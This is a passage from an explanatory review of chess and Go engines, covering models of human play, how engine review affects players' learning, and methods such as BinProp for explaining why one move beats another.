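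In a more relevant test, Dziwniel and Lu sampled moves from their model's probabilities and used Stockfish to identify the blunders. In positions where players were almost out of time, people blundered 11.6% of the time and the model 11.4%. A version trained without clock information blundered 9.5% of the time. When the first model was given the same positions with the clock input changed to show plenty of time, its rate fell to 9.0%. A correction that ignores the clock will therefore overestimate a player's chances of finding a difficult move in a hurry.

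### Choosing a move by its expected result

With a human-move model and an engine, a program can estimate how a move will turn out for a particular kind of player. It multiplies the probability of each continuation by its expected result, then adds the products.

Take an invented example. Move A scores +0.80, but only if the player finds a difficult follow-up. Players at this level find it 30% of the time and otherwise fall to −3.00. Move B scores only +0.30, but they find a good follow-up 90% of the time and otherwise fall to −0.50. Lichess's formula converts the four scores into expected results:

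| | Follow-up found | Follow-up missed | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 30% of the time, worth 57% | 70% of the time, worth 25% | 35% |
| Move B | 90% of the time, worth 53% | 10% of the time, worth 45% | 52% |

An engine rates A half a pawn higher than B, but this player would do better with B by 17 percentage points. The probabilities would have to be badly wrong for A to be this player's better choice. If B's figures stay the same, A is better only for players who find its follow-up at least 84% of the time.

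The conversion adds some error for players rated far below 2300, for whom plentifulnoodles found a flatter curve. If the curve were half as steep, the expected results would be 42% and 51%, so B would still be better, but by a smaller margin. The example also assumes that the opponent's reply is known. In a real position, a program would also use the same kind of model to average over the opponent's likely replies.

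Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, built engines on this principle and tested them in team games. Each team paired a strong engine with a weak partner, the version of Maia trained on players rated 1100. A coin toss before every move decided which one played, and the two could not communicate. A brilliant move was therefore of little use if it began an attack that the partner couldn't continue well.

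One of their engines looked two plies ahead. For each candidate move, it considered every outcome of the next two coin tosses, used Maia to predict the weak players' moves, and averaged the resulting win probabilities. Its team scored 66.5% against a team of Leela and an identical weak partner. Playing alone against Leela in ordinary chess, the same engine scored 14%. A second engine added tree search to Maia. It scored 0.5% alone against Leela, but its team still beat Leela's. The third engine was a version of Leela retrained on team games, and its team also beat the original Leela's.

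The two-ply engine's own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, losing an average of 1.4 points of win probability compared with Leela's 1.2. But its partner lost 3.4 points per move, while Leela's partner lost 4.2. The two-ply engine gave up a little accuracy in its own moves to make the weak players' moves turn out better for its team.

People also adjust their choices to suit weaker partners. In hand and brain, a related team game, the stronger player names a type of piece and the weaker one chooses the move. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said he often picks a second-best option because it suits his partner better. But Hamade and colleagues did not test their engines with people, so it remains unproven that a human partner would benefit as Maia did.

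### What the correction loses

Move B is better advice for the next game, but A is still the better move. A player who always receives B will never learn the follow-up that makes A work. The correction can help here if the program shows both numbers. A is worth 57% to someone who finds the follow-up and 35% to a typical player at this level, so learning that one idea could be worth up to 22 points in similar positions. A coach might recommend B during a tournament and spend the next lesson on A. (A later section, "Fitting the advice to novices and experts", deals with how to explain such a move at different levels.)

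Players with the same rating also differ in what they know. One player rated 1500 may know the follow-up to A by heart, while another may never have seen it. Hamade and colleagues measured the effect of ignoring these differences by replacing the standard weak partner with models of 23 individual players, while the strong engine still used the general Maia model nearest to each player's rating. The median score fell from 66.5% to 53.3%. The engine still did significantly better than Leela with 18 of the 23, so a general model is useful, but much of the benefit depends on knowing the individual player.

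A more serious risk is that the calculation rewards traps. A third invented option, Move C, leads to +3.00 if the opponent falls for a trap and −1.00 if not. If 60% of opponents fall for it, its expected result is 61%, the best of the three moves. As the player improves and meets stronger opponents, that share might drop to 20%. The expected result is then 48%, lower than B's, and the player has got used to making a move that loses a pawn's worth of advantage against a good reply.

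The team games show that this can happen. Part of the two-ply engine's success came from tricking the other team's weak player, whose next move became worse by 1.4 points of win probability. Engines designed around players rated 1900 also worked well when the weak players were rated 1100, but engines designed around players rated 1100 did not always work when the weak players were rated 1900. Hamade and colleagues suspect that these engines had learned to play inferior moves as bait that stronger players did not take.

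A program can reduce this risk by predicting errors only for the player it advises and assuming that the opponent always finds the best reply. Move C is then worth 41% and drops below B. This assumption is too pessimistic for someone who needs a win from a bad position, where setting a trap may be the best chance. In that case the program could show both figures, 61% against typical opponents and 41% against a correct reply, so the player knows how much of the expected result depends on the opponent's mistake.

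## How players use and misuse engine review

Most players review their games with an ordinary engine, which doesn't account for how humans play. Coaches and strong players have often described the bad habits this leads to, based on what they see in students and spectators. Researchers have tested only a few of these habits directly, but several large studies measure how engine use affects players' skill.

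### Misreading the score and the first choice

In *Why You Shouldn't Always Trust The Engine*, a Lichess blog post, grandmaster Noël Studer presents an exercise he gave a student. White is winning and has three tempting options: continue an attack that forces checkmate in seven moves, take a free rook, or exchange queens. Most beginners take the rook, which lets Black draw by checking the white king endlessly.

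An engine would score the position after that capture at 0.00, but Black is now well behind in material and still has to find the checks. If Black gives a different check, White can move the king to the wrong square and allow checkmate on the next move. A player reviewing the game could easily misread the 0.00 as a simple draw.

Players can also read too much into small changes. *The Engine Is An Oracle*, another Lichess blog post, advises them to ignore differences of less than half a pawn and look for big swings. On Lichess's curve, a move that takes the evaluation from 0.00 to −0.10 lowers the player's win probability by 0.9 percentage points, and one that takes it to −0.30 lowers it by 2.8. By Chess.com's limits, the first move is "excellent" and the second "good". Losing half a pawn from a level position lowers win probability by 4.6 points, just below the threshold for an inaccuracy,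 so the blog's rule of thumb roughly agrees with the labels.

Copying the engine's first choice is a subtler mistake. In Studer's exercise, the engine picks the forced checkmate, but Studer recommends exchanging queens. The exchange makes the game longer but almost certainly wins, while an attack that White is 95% sure about could lose the other 5% of the time. In lost positions, Studer gives the opposite advice. He would rather be at −10 with queens on the board and some counterplay than at −3 in a quiet endgame he is sure to lose.

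Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with twenty club players in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*. They trained a network on 256 million positions from Lichess blitz games to predict how players of a given rating would score from a position. This let them compare Stockfish's first choice with the move the network predicted would give a player of that rating the best result. The club players played 600 games in all. In each game, the program made one move for the player, who then finished the game against a bot. The move was Stockfish's choice, the network's choice or an ordinary human move.

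Players rated below 2000 scored significantly better after the network's move than after Stockfish's, and for the weakest players the gap was over 35 percentage points. Above 2000 there was no difference. These gaps are much larger than in an average position, because the researchers picked positions where they expected a gap of at least 20 points. In simulations with randomly chosen positions, the network's move was better by just over two points for players rated 800 and by 0.3 points for players rated 2400. Copying the engine therefore lowers a player's expected score only slightly on a typical move, but can lower it a great deal in particular positions.

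The simulations also suggest why players may not notice this problem during review. When the program chose most of a player's moves, Stockfish's choices gave better results than the network's. Similarly, someone who reviews with the engine running always has the follow-up on the screen.

### Judging and thinking with the answer on screen

Engines also distort how spectators judge strong players. In *Do Not Misuse Your Chess Computer!*, the grandmaster Gregory Serper recalls watching a game from the 2016 world championship match between Magnus Carlsen and Sergey Karjakin with the engine off. He saw that Karjakin faced a deadly threat and that moving the queen to d3 would allow a simple combination, but he couldn't find a defence. Karjakin, with about two minutes left, moved his queen to d3. He explained afterwards that he had seen the combination but no way to stop the threat, so he chose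 the lesser evil. Spectators with engines running insisted that the correct move, queen to a4, was obvious, and some claimed they would have found it in ten seconds without help.

In a rapid game from the same match, Carlsen missed a winning sequence. Serper later showed the position to his students rated above 1400, and almost all of them solved it in under 30 seconds. Unlike Carlsen, though, they knew there was something to find.

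In *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues measured how much it helps players to know that a position is critical. About 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles, played full games under three conditions: no help, an alert when a position was critical, or being shown the best move at those moments. The alerts improved both the move played at that point and the moves that followed. For experts, an alert gave over 70% of the benefit of seeing the best move, while weaker players gained less from it. A spectator who sees the score jump gets the same kind of alert, even without looking at the engine's move.

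Showing players the best move helped more at that moment, and they moved quickly, but they took longer and made more mistakes when they then had to continue alone. Overall, they still did better than with no help. The experiment measured play within a game, so it can't show whether relying on the program has lasting effects.

Serper says that after years of relying on engines, some people forget how to think for themselves and come to believe that only computers can find good moves. He quotes the grandmaster Boris Gelfand, who advises young players to study for years without a computer. Gelfand in turn cites the former world champion Garry Kasparov, who says the main thing about engines is knowing "when to turn it on and when to turn it off".

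### Dismissing sound criticism as "an engine move"

Some players make the opposite mistake and dismiss almost everything the engine recommends as "an engine move" that no human would play. In *The Engine Is An Oracle*, the author, who plays about four blitz games a day and reviews them with an engine, can't remember the last time its output made no sense. Usually the author overlooked the move but can see that it is right. When the reason isn't clear, playing a few moves on the board and watching the engine's replies almost always reveals it, though the author admits that this is easier for stronger players.

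The experiment by Narayanan and colleagues shows that the complaint is sometimes fair, because some of the best moves are bad choices for weaker players. But it isn't a good reason to ignore the engine when it points out a hanging piece. Playing the recommended move out against the engine is a reasonable way to tell the difference. If the point becomes clear within a few moves, the player missed it, but if every move is a new surprise, the player can set the recommendation aside for now.

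### What Lichess players gain from reviewing

Lichess offers free Stockfish analysis of finished games and marks the games for which someone has requested it. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) used these marks to study 403,010 games that 52,251 people played against bots. It covered each person's first 50 such games. Bots don't request analysis and few other people would bother, so the request almost certainly came from the human player.

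Players requested analysis for 15% of their games, and 71% of players never requested any. Players had a 21% chance of analysing a win but only an 11% chance of analysing a loss. The odds of analysing a loss were roughly 23% higher for players rated about 300 points higher.

Riedl and Bogert then looked at whether players' accuracy improved in later games. In a simple comparison, later accuracy was 0.05 percentage points higher for each loss a player had analysed and 0.05 points lower for each analysed win. At that rate, a player would need to analyse 20 losses to gain one point, while accuracy typically varies by about 6.5 points from game to game.

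Even this small gain may not come from the engine, since people who study their losses may be keener to improve and may practise more in other ways. Riedl and Bogert tried to remove the effect of motivation by using two other influences on whether a player requested an analysis: whether the player had used the feature before, and how many games other people analysed that day, which falls when the servers have problems. After this correction, the effect of engine feedback was zero for both wins and losses. An earlier version of the paper, *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, had concluded that feedback on losses improves later play.

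The correction works only if the two influences are unrelated to motivation. That is doubtful for the first, because keen players probably discover the feature sooner. The data also don't show how players used an analysis, so someone who glanced at the accuracy score counts the same as someone who spent an hour on the critical position. The study is good evidence that access to an engine doesn't improve play by itself, but weak evidence about whether careful review does.

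It also suggests that engines may widen the gap between players. Before any correction for motivation, the estimated gain in accuracy from each analysed game was 0.037 points for the stronger half of players and 0.021 for the weaker half. The stronger players also analysed more of their losses.

### A trial of help on demand

A randomised trial avoids the problem of motivation because the researchers decide who gets which kind of help. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani ran a 12-week trial with chess club members. According to *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026), the 216 participants had at least a year of training, and about half were 18 or younger. They could earn up to $150 in bonuses.

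All participants played training games on the same website against an engine set to their level. *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, a page about the website, describes the help they received. In critical positions, an alert appeared to show that there was a best move to find. After they moved, the program either confirmed that they had found it or showed it to them with an explanation. The only difference between the groups was that players in one could also press a button at any time to see the best move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

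In *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* (INSEAD Knowledge), Poulidis reports that players who could press a button for AI help improved by 30%, while players without the button improved by 64%. Those with the button played better during training but worse in tests without help. They pressed it about five times per game in the first week and 11 times in the last. They also completed 24% fewer training games, and many said that using the button made success less satisfying. Their smaller improvement may therefore come partly from less practice, as well as from less effort in each game.

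Asking for help harmed learning when the position was difficult but within the player's reach. It made little difference when the position was trivial or far beyond the player's ability. Players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the trial lost less from having the help button, but stronger players did not lose less than weaker ones.

The players understood the problem. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Glessmer notes that 40% of the group with the button chose no tips at all when asked what training they would want in future. In Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*, Hamsa Bastani says the difference between the groups remained weeks after training ended. She suggests making learners wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting hints per session, though the trial tested neither.

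Both groups improved more than club members who hadn't taken part. That comparison is weaker, because those members may have been less interested in improving to begin with.

### Chess computers and Go professionals

Chess players had engines as opponents long before they had them as advisers. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used the gap between the arrival of chess computers on the market in Western Europe in 1977 and their availability in the Soviet Union, which began only around 1989. Their working paper covers more than 50,000 players and 1.6 million tournament games from 1970 to 2000. The abstract of the published version gives a smaller sample of over 20,000 players and 500,000 games.

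Gaessler and Piezunka found in their working paper that access to chess computers raised players' Elo ratings by about 11 points, which increases the expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%. Western players pulled ahead of Soviet players after 1977, and the difference disappeared after Soviet players gained access too. The researchers knew only where players lived, not who used a chess computer. Many Western players presumably never did, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

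The benefit went mainly to players weaker than the best machine on sale at the time, and it was greater in countries with fewer chess events, where human opponents were harder to find. But players with access to computers were less successful at exploiting their opponents' blunders. Gaessler and Piezunka suggest this is because a machine doesn't make careless mistakes, so its opponents get no practice in exploiting them.

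For professional Go players, the change came much later and more suddenly. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and in February 2017 Leela became the first publicly available Go program to surpass the best professionals. (Leela Chess Zero is a separate program.) Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, examined the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019. Before Leela's release, a professional's average move had a win rate 2.47 percentage points below the best move's, as judged by a later program. Afterwards the gap shrank by 0.76 points, or about 31%.

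The professionals also played the program's top move more often. Tournaments forbid computer help, so the players must have learned these moves beforehand. Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players, and less skilled professionals gained more than the best ones. Choi and colleagues had no record of who used the programs, and every professional could have used them, so there was no proper control group. The main evidence is that move quality had been fairly steady until the release and then rose at once.

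Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used KataGo to assess 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Players could have improved by memorising the engine's openings, so the researchers looked for improvement where memorisation would help little. They found it in moves that differed from KataGo's choice, in moves that followed an opponent's departure from KataGo's line, and in moves 21 to 50, by which point nearly every game had diverged from all earlier games.

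Professionals also began to leave known sequences earlier, and their new moves improved. In each game, Shin and colleagues identified the first move that produced a sequence never seen before in their data. Before 2016, these moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' index of quality. Afterwards, they scored only 0.09 points lower.

On Lichess, by contrast, Riedl and Bogert found that heavier users of engine analysis were more likely to repeat their recent openings. The variety of openings on the site also fell after updates that mentioned the analysis feature, but rose after other updates. The two findings are compatible because players can abandon old sequences and still choose the same new ones as everyone else, particularly if they all consult the same engine.

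### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. Gaessler and Piezunka compared having a chess computer with having none. In the club trial, everyone had a computer's help, and the trial tested whether unlimited access to answers made that help better or worse. The group with unlimited access could have learned more than it would have without a computer, but still much less than the other group.

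The timing of help matters. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that a chess computer replaces the opponent, so players still have to find their own moves. The button in the club trial instead replaced the player's own thinking. The same paper cites a high school mathematics experiment in which access to ordinary ChatGPT raised students' practice grades by 48% but lowered their grades on exams without it by 17%. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) similarly found that people performed worse and gave up sooner once they lost the AI's help. More structured help can avoid some of this. *HelpCoach* (2026) tested a tool that guides people in asking an AI for help, and their knowledge scores rose by 1.9 points, versus 0.3 in the comparison group.

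**Seeing the reasoning may help, but it doesn't make up for asking too early.** The button in the club trial showed the idea behind the move and a continuation, and players still learned less. The Go professionals could see a good deal more than a single answer. Their programs displayed several good moves with win rates, and the best replies to any move they tried. Shin Jin-seo, then the world's top-ranked player, called studying these win rates "the new way I learn". In the 11 months between AlphaGo's victory and Leela's release, professionals could study AlphaGo's games but couldn't ask the program about moves of their own, and their play hardly improved. This fits the idea that being able to test alternatives matters, although the professionals also had far fewer computer games to study in that period. None of these studies isolated the effect by giving one group the bare answer and another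 the same answer with reasons. (The section "Fitting the advice to novices and experts" covers trials of written explanations.)

**Skill alone doesn't predict who benefits.** Weaker players gained most among chess-computer users and Go professionals, while stronger players gained more on Lichess. In the club trial, skill didn't protect players from the harm of having the button. Motivation may explain more. Go professionals' income depends on playing well without a computer, so even the weakest have a strong reason to study carefully, whereas many Lichess users play for fun. The keenest players in the club trial also lost least from having the button.

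### A review procedure

None of these studies tested a complete method for reviewing games, and the strongest evidence concerns help given during training games rather than after them. The procedure below therefore combines experimental results with coaching practice.

1. **Analyse the game without the engine.** Write down the main variations and the lessons of the game, as Serper recommends, and include games you lost. This step is coaching practice. The club trial supports the principle of trying first, but it didn't test written analysis.

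2. **Choose a few moments by loss in win probability.** Suppose a player's three worst moves took the score from +0.30 to −1.20, from +7.00 to +4.50, and from −0.10 to −0.35. On Lichess's curve, these cost about 14, 9 and 2 percentage points. The first deserves the most time, although the second lost more centipawns, and the third can wait. Coaches recommend looking for large swings, but no trial here compared ways of choosing positions.

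3. **Look for a better move before revealing the engine's.** Keep the engine's moves hidden and spend up to ten minutes on the position. This is the step with the most experimental support. Alerts without answers improved play in the experiment by Poulidis and colleagues, and club players learned more when they couldn't reveal the move in advance. The ten minutes come from an exercise in *The Engine Is An Oracle*. Novices benefit less from a bare alert, so if they get stuck they should look at the answer and move on.

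4. **Compare the engine's move with your own.** Play your own move on the board and find the reply that causes trouble. Then play the engine's move and try to continue without help. Comparing the moves is coaching practice. If you can't follow up the engine's move, look for a simpler one that gives up little. The experiment by Narayanan and colleagues supports this for players below 2000, but only as a way to score better, since the experiment didn't measure learning.

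5. **Try the position again without the engine.** Wait a few days, then play it out against a person or a bot, and look for the same idea in a different position. The club trial shows why this check is necessary, because the players who did better with help did worse without it. But the trial used such tests only to measure learning, so the value of retesting as a way to learn, and the best time to wait, remain a matter of judgment.

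## Explaining a move by comparing it with the alternative

A player who asks why Black's king should go to b8 in the Fischer endgame usually has another move in mind. If that move is c7, the answer is that White's king goes to c5 and takes the opposition. If it is d8, White's king goes to b5, and Black's king is too far away to reach b7 and face it. Both answers are true, but each helps only a player who was considering the move it addresses.

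Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research from philosophy and psychology and found that people ask why something happened instead of something else they expected. An answer to that question, called a contrastive explanation, can be easier to give than a full one. According to *Explainable AI* (2017), the philosopher Peter Lipton argued that the explainer needs to understand only the difference between the two cases, not every cause of either. Miller adds that probabilities explain less well than causes. A fall in win probability shows a player how serious a mistake was, but not why it was a mistake.

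The difference between two moves often isn't visible on the board immediately. In the Fischer endgame it appears one ply later, when White's king moves up, but in a middlegame it can take ten plies or more. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) proposed that artificial agents explain an action by comparing its expected consequences with those of an alternative.

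### Which alternative to compare

Evidence that the comparison helps people learn comes from outside chess. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters, such as a retired 62-year-old woman who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. Participants did five tasks alone, 14 with one of several kinds of help, and five more alone.

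The ordinary explanation listed every reason the AI chose pilates. The contrastive one named resistance training, the exercise most people would probably pick, and covered only the difference between the two, which was that pilates does more for flexibility.

| Help during the 14 tasks | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Reasons for the AI's choice only | 39% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% |
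| Contrast with the participant's own answer | 43% |
| Contrast with a predicted common answer | 47% |

Participants learned significantly more from the contrast with a predicted answer than from the ordinary explanation. They did not learn significantly more from the contrast with their own answer, which is surprising, since it addresses what they actually thought. But the difference between the two contrasts was not significant either, and participants who had already agreed with the AI received an ordinary explanation instead of a contrast. The last five tasks came straight after the training, so the experiment did not measure lasting effects.

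A chess program could use the same design. During a review, it has a record of the player's move. For a position the player hasn't faced, it could use a human-move model such as Maia to predict the move people at that level would most likely choose.

### Highlighting the pieces that matter

Earlier methods marked important pieces without comparing the move with a particular alternative. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) removed pieces from the board one at a time and had Stockfish score the moves again. In one example, White's bishop moves to b6, where it attacks a rook and a queen at once and is protected by a knight. The knight matters because removing it makes this move in particular much worse. Two older methods also highlighted White's own queen, even though removing it makes every move worse and so doesn't help explain the choice of this one.

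The method combines two measurements for each piece. It first converts the values of all the moves into shares that add up to 1, and Δp is the amount by which the chosen move's share falls when the piece disappears. K is close to 1 if the balance among the other moves stays the same, and close to 0 if it changes a lot. The importance of the piece is the harmonic mean of the two:

importance = 2·K·Δp / (K + Δp)

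If K is 0.9, a piece with a Δp of 0.6 gets an importance of 0.72, and one with a Δp of 0.05 gets 0.09.

Puri and colleagues gave 15 puzzles to 40 players rated 1600 to 2000, with or without a map of the important pieces.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 78 seconds |
| Puri and colleagues' method | 72.4% | 67 seconds |
| Older method that marks many pieces | 40.8% | 71 seconds |
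| Older method that marks few pieces | 24.6% | 102 seconds |

Players did better with good highlighting than with none, but worse with bad highlighting. (Puri and colleagues write that the last method was marginally better than no map, but their figures show the opposite.) Because the maps explained the correct move, they also gave away which pieces took part in the solution. This hint would raise the success rate even if players learned nothing from it, and the trial had no later puzzles without maps to test whether they had learned.

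*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) instead divides the score of a whole position among its pieces. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a joint result among the people who produced it. Stockfish scores the position with many combinations of pieces removed, and Lichess's formula converts the scores into win probabilities. Each piece's credit is the average change in win probability when it is added, taken over every order in which the pieces could be added.

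Suppose each side has a king and a rook, and the position is a draw. Adding White's rook to a board with only the kings raises White's win probability from 50% to about 100%. Adding it when Black already has a rook raises it from about 0% to 50%. White's rook therefore contributes 50 percentage points and Black's contributes −50. Adding both to the starting 50% gives 50%, which is White's win probability in the full position.

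In one of Spinnato's positions, White's active rook is worth 56 points and Black's trapped rook only 32. In another, a white pawn helps Black because it gets in the way of White's checkmates. These values are averages over boards that may never arise, so White would not necessarily lose 56 points if the active rook were removed. The number of combinations doubles with each added piece, so the method can handle only about 14 pieces besides the kings, and it takes roughly five minutes per position. Spinnato did not test it with learners.

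The Fischer endgame shows what these methods leave unexplained. Neither method can remove a king, so the pawn is the only piece they can assess. The position is a draw with or without the pawn, so Spinnato's method would give it a contribution of zero. The reason for king to b8 is the combination of three empty squares and whose turn it is when the kings face each other. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't highlight empty squares.

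Highlighting the right pieces gives only part of the reason for a move. In another example from Puri and colleagues, White gives up the queen on h7, and the map highlights the queen, a rook and a bishop. The player still has to see that Black's king must take the queen, that the rook then gives checkmate on h5, and that the bishop matters because it guards g6. They explain this sequence in words because the map can't show it.

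In *Check Mate*, Mücke and Pfahler (2022) found a similar gap with a network they had trained to recognise checkmate. Several standard attribution methods highlighted the king and the attacking queen but gave little weight to two pawns that closed off the king's escape, one by guarding a square and the other by blocking one. Seeing the pawns' role, unlike the queen's attack, requires looking a move ahead.

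### Comparing the positions that follow

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) explains why one move is better than another by comparing the positions each leads to. Its method, BinProp (short for "binary properties"), looks for a property that tends to be true after the better move and false after the worse one.

Stockfish plays on from both moves, choosing for both sides, for at least six plies and until it reaches a quiet position, with no king in check and no obvious capture. From there it tries up to six good moves at each turn for up to 12 more plies. The positives are the resulting positions that follow the better move and keep its advantage, while the negatives follow the worse move and lack that advantage. In Press and Golubev's test set, these positions came 8 to 26 plies after the choice.

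BinProp also needs a stock of possible reasons, called motifs, which it builds once for each language model. The model writes each motif as a short Python program that takes a position and returns True or False. BinProp runs the program on 100,000 positions in which the player to move is ahead by 1.25 to 2.50 pawns and 100,000 in which that player is behind by as much. The difference between how often it returns True in the two sets, Δ, measures how useful the motif is in general. For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, so its Δ is 56 percentage points.

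BinProp keeps a motif only if Δ is above one point. It also filters out near-duplicates. If more than 70% of the winning positions that fit a new motif also fit an existing one, BinProp replaces the old motif when the new one has a higher Δ and otherwise rejects the new one. For example, it rejected a surplus of pieces other than pawns, which was true in 10,870 winning positions, because the player was ahead in material in all of them.

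The model makes 100 proposals and receives the result of each, often with positions where the motif failed. The eight language models in the study ended up with between 11 and 44 motifs each. The motifs range from familiar ideas, such as having both bishops when the opponent doesn't, to unusual ones, such as an opponent whose pieces are stuck defending.

To explain a move, BinProp checks each motif against four positives and four negatives. Fit is the share of positives where the motif is true or the share of negatives where it is false, whichever is lower. BinProp ranks the motifs by fit times Δ. Anthropic's model Opus 5 produced a material motif with a Δ of 48.4 points and one about weak squares around the enemy king with a Δ of 9.5. Suppose the material motif is true in two of the four positives and false in every negative, while the weak-squares motif classifies all eight boards correctly.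 The material motif still ranks higher, at 24.2 against 9.5.

This formula seems to matter less than the check on fit. In tests with four of the models, picking at random among motifs that passed the check worked about as well as the full ranking. Ranking by Δ without the check was much worse. For Qwen3.5, it lowered the score described below from 17.8% to 1.6%.

Finally, BinProp records which facts on the board made the motif true, and a language model turns them into a readable sentence. In a position from a game between Carlsen and Arjun Erigaisi, these facts were that White's bishop and queen attacked three squares near Black's king, one of them undefended, while Black had no such attack in return. (The section "Checking explanations for errors and omissions" deals with mistakes in the prose.)

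### Exposing a useless reason

A motif can separate the positives from the negatives by accident. In one of Press and Golubev's examples, the best move is a pawn capture on d4 and the second best is a queen capture on b5. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" is true in the positions after the pawn capture and false in those after the queen capture. It separates the two sets perfectly but does little to explain why one side is better.

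Press and Golubev expose such motifs with a third group of positions, the nearby negatives. These begin with the best move and follow a good continuation until the player makes a weaker move and loses the advantage. The boards look much like the positives. In the example, Black still has a pawn on d6 after losing the advantage, so the motif wrongly returns True.

The generalization score is the motif's lowest accuracy across three groups of positions that the language model has not seen: eight positives, eight negatives and eight nearby negatives. If the d6 motif is right on all the positives and negatives but wrong on all the nearby negatives, its score is 0, even though its average accuracy is 67%. A motif that is right on seven of the eight positions in every group scores 87.5%.

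Most of the reasons language models gave without BinProp failed this test. Press and Golubev showed the models the same eight boards and asked for general chess concepts. In one case, Anthropic's Fable 5 answered that White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5. In another, Opus 5 answered that each side had a queen and at least one rook. Both motifs were true in every nearby negative and scored zero.

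### How much better the reasons are

The chess test used 100 positions from master games. In each, the best move gave an advantage of about one pawn, and the alternative was at least 0.75 pawns worse. On Lichess's curve, a gap of 0.75 pawns lowers the player's winning chances by about seven percentage points, enough for Chess.com to call the alternative an inaccuracy. The table shows each model's average generalization score when answering directly and when using BinProp.

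| Model | Chess, direct | Chess, BinProp | Go, direct | Go, BinProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% | 15.9% | 31.4% |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% | 19.0% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% | 18.1% | 30.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1% | 23.3% | 14.1% | 29.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.9% | 21.6% | 14.1% | 27.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% | 5.1% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% | 24.5% | 30.0% |
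| Qwen3.5 | 10.2% | 17.4% | 10.9% | 26.4% |

In chess the average rose from 7.9% to 23.5%. The improvement is clear for every model except DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 8.8.

Even 29.6% is low, because a typical motif still fails badly on at least one of the three groups. Better reasons were available, since the average would have been 66% if someone who knew the test results had picked the best motif that any model selected for each position. The test leaves out forced checkmates, overwhelming advantages and positions in the middle of an exchange, so its results apply to quiet, modest advantages, whereas many club players' mistakes are cruder.

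Higher generalization scores seem to reflect better chess knowledge. Press and Golubev drew many sets of ten motifs, weighted each set to predict Stockfish's evaluations, and used the weighted set to choose between pairs of continuations. The choices made with higher-scoring sets matched Stockfish's more often, and the correlation between generalization score and agreement was 0.66.

But the score is a poor way to compare different kinds of explanation. An adapted version of Cui and colleagues' written strategies scored only 2.4%. A strategy describes how to answer each of the opponent's replies, and converting it into a yes-or-no test of a single board probably loses much of that.

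The method for Go was much the same, except that the language models built new motifs from positions KataGo had scored. Qwen3.5, when answering directly, named three black stones on one fixed part of the board. GPT-5.6 Sol, using BinProp, found a motif that applies anywhere on the board. It compares how many stones each side has in groups that are close to capture, with only one or two empty points left next to them.

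Press and Golubev also examined AlphaGo's move 37 from its second game against Lee Sedol. They found three motifs that are present eight plies after that move but not eight plies after any of KataGo's three preferred alternatives. With dozens of motifs to choose from, a few could fit this pattern across four continuations by chance, so the result is weak evidence that these three were the reason for the move.

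BinProp raised every model's score in shogi (Japanese chess). In draughts, it raised the scores of seven of the eight models, but Fable 5's score fell from 35.5% to 24.1%.

### What titled players preferred

Fifteen titled players compared BinProp's explanations with the direct ones. Nine were FIDE Masters, three were International Masters, and none was a grandmaster. Each question showed two positions and two explanations from the same language model, without naming the method behind either. The players chose the one that better explained why a position was good for White or Black.

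They preferred BinProp in 59.9% of 232 choices. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the result doesn't rule out an even split.

Two players who answered the same question also made the same choice only 63% of the time. As a rough calculation, suppose each player picks the more popular explanation in a pair with probability p. Two players then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 63% when p is about 76%. Even if a method always produced the more popular explanation, players would choose it only about 76% of the time, so 59.9% is a better result than it looks.

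On questions where all the players agreed, they chose BinProp 74.6% of the time, but this covers only 71 choices, so the interval is even wider, from 48.4% to 94.7%. The evidence that players prefer explanations with higher generalization scores is slightly firmer. Where at least three quarters of the players agreed, they chose the higher-scoring explanation 68.4% of the time, with an interval from 51.4% to 84.0%. That calculation treats the set of questions as fixed, although the players' answers determined which questions qualified.

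The study measured which explanation strong players liked, not whether anyone played better after reading it. The motifs that score best may still be hard to learn from. Nineteen of Fable 5's 20 motifs combine several ideas. For example, "concrete target with safe camp" can be true because of a profitable capture, a weak pawn, a trapped piece or an attack on the king, among other things. A learner needs to know which of these applies, so the recorded facts are more useful than the motif's name.

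### A good reason need not be the engine's reason

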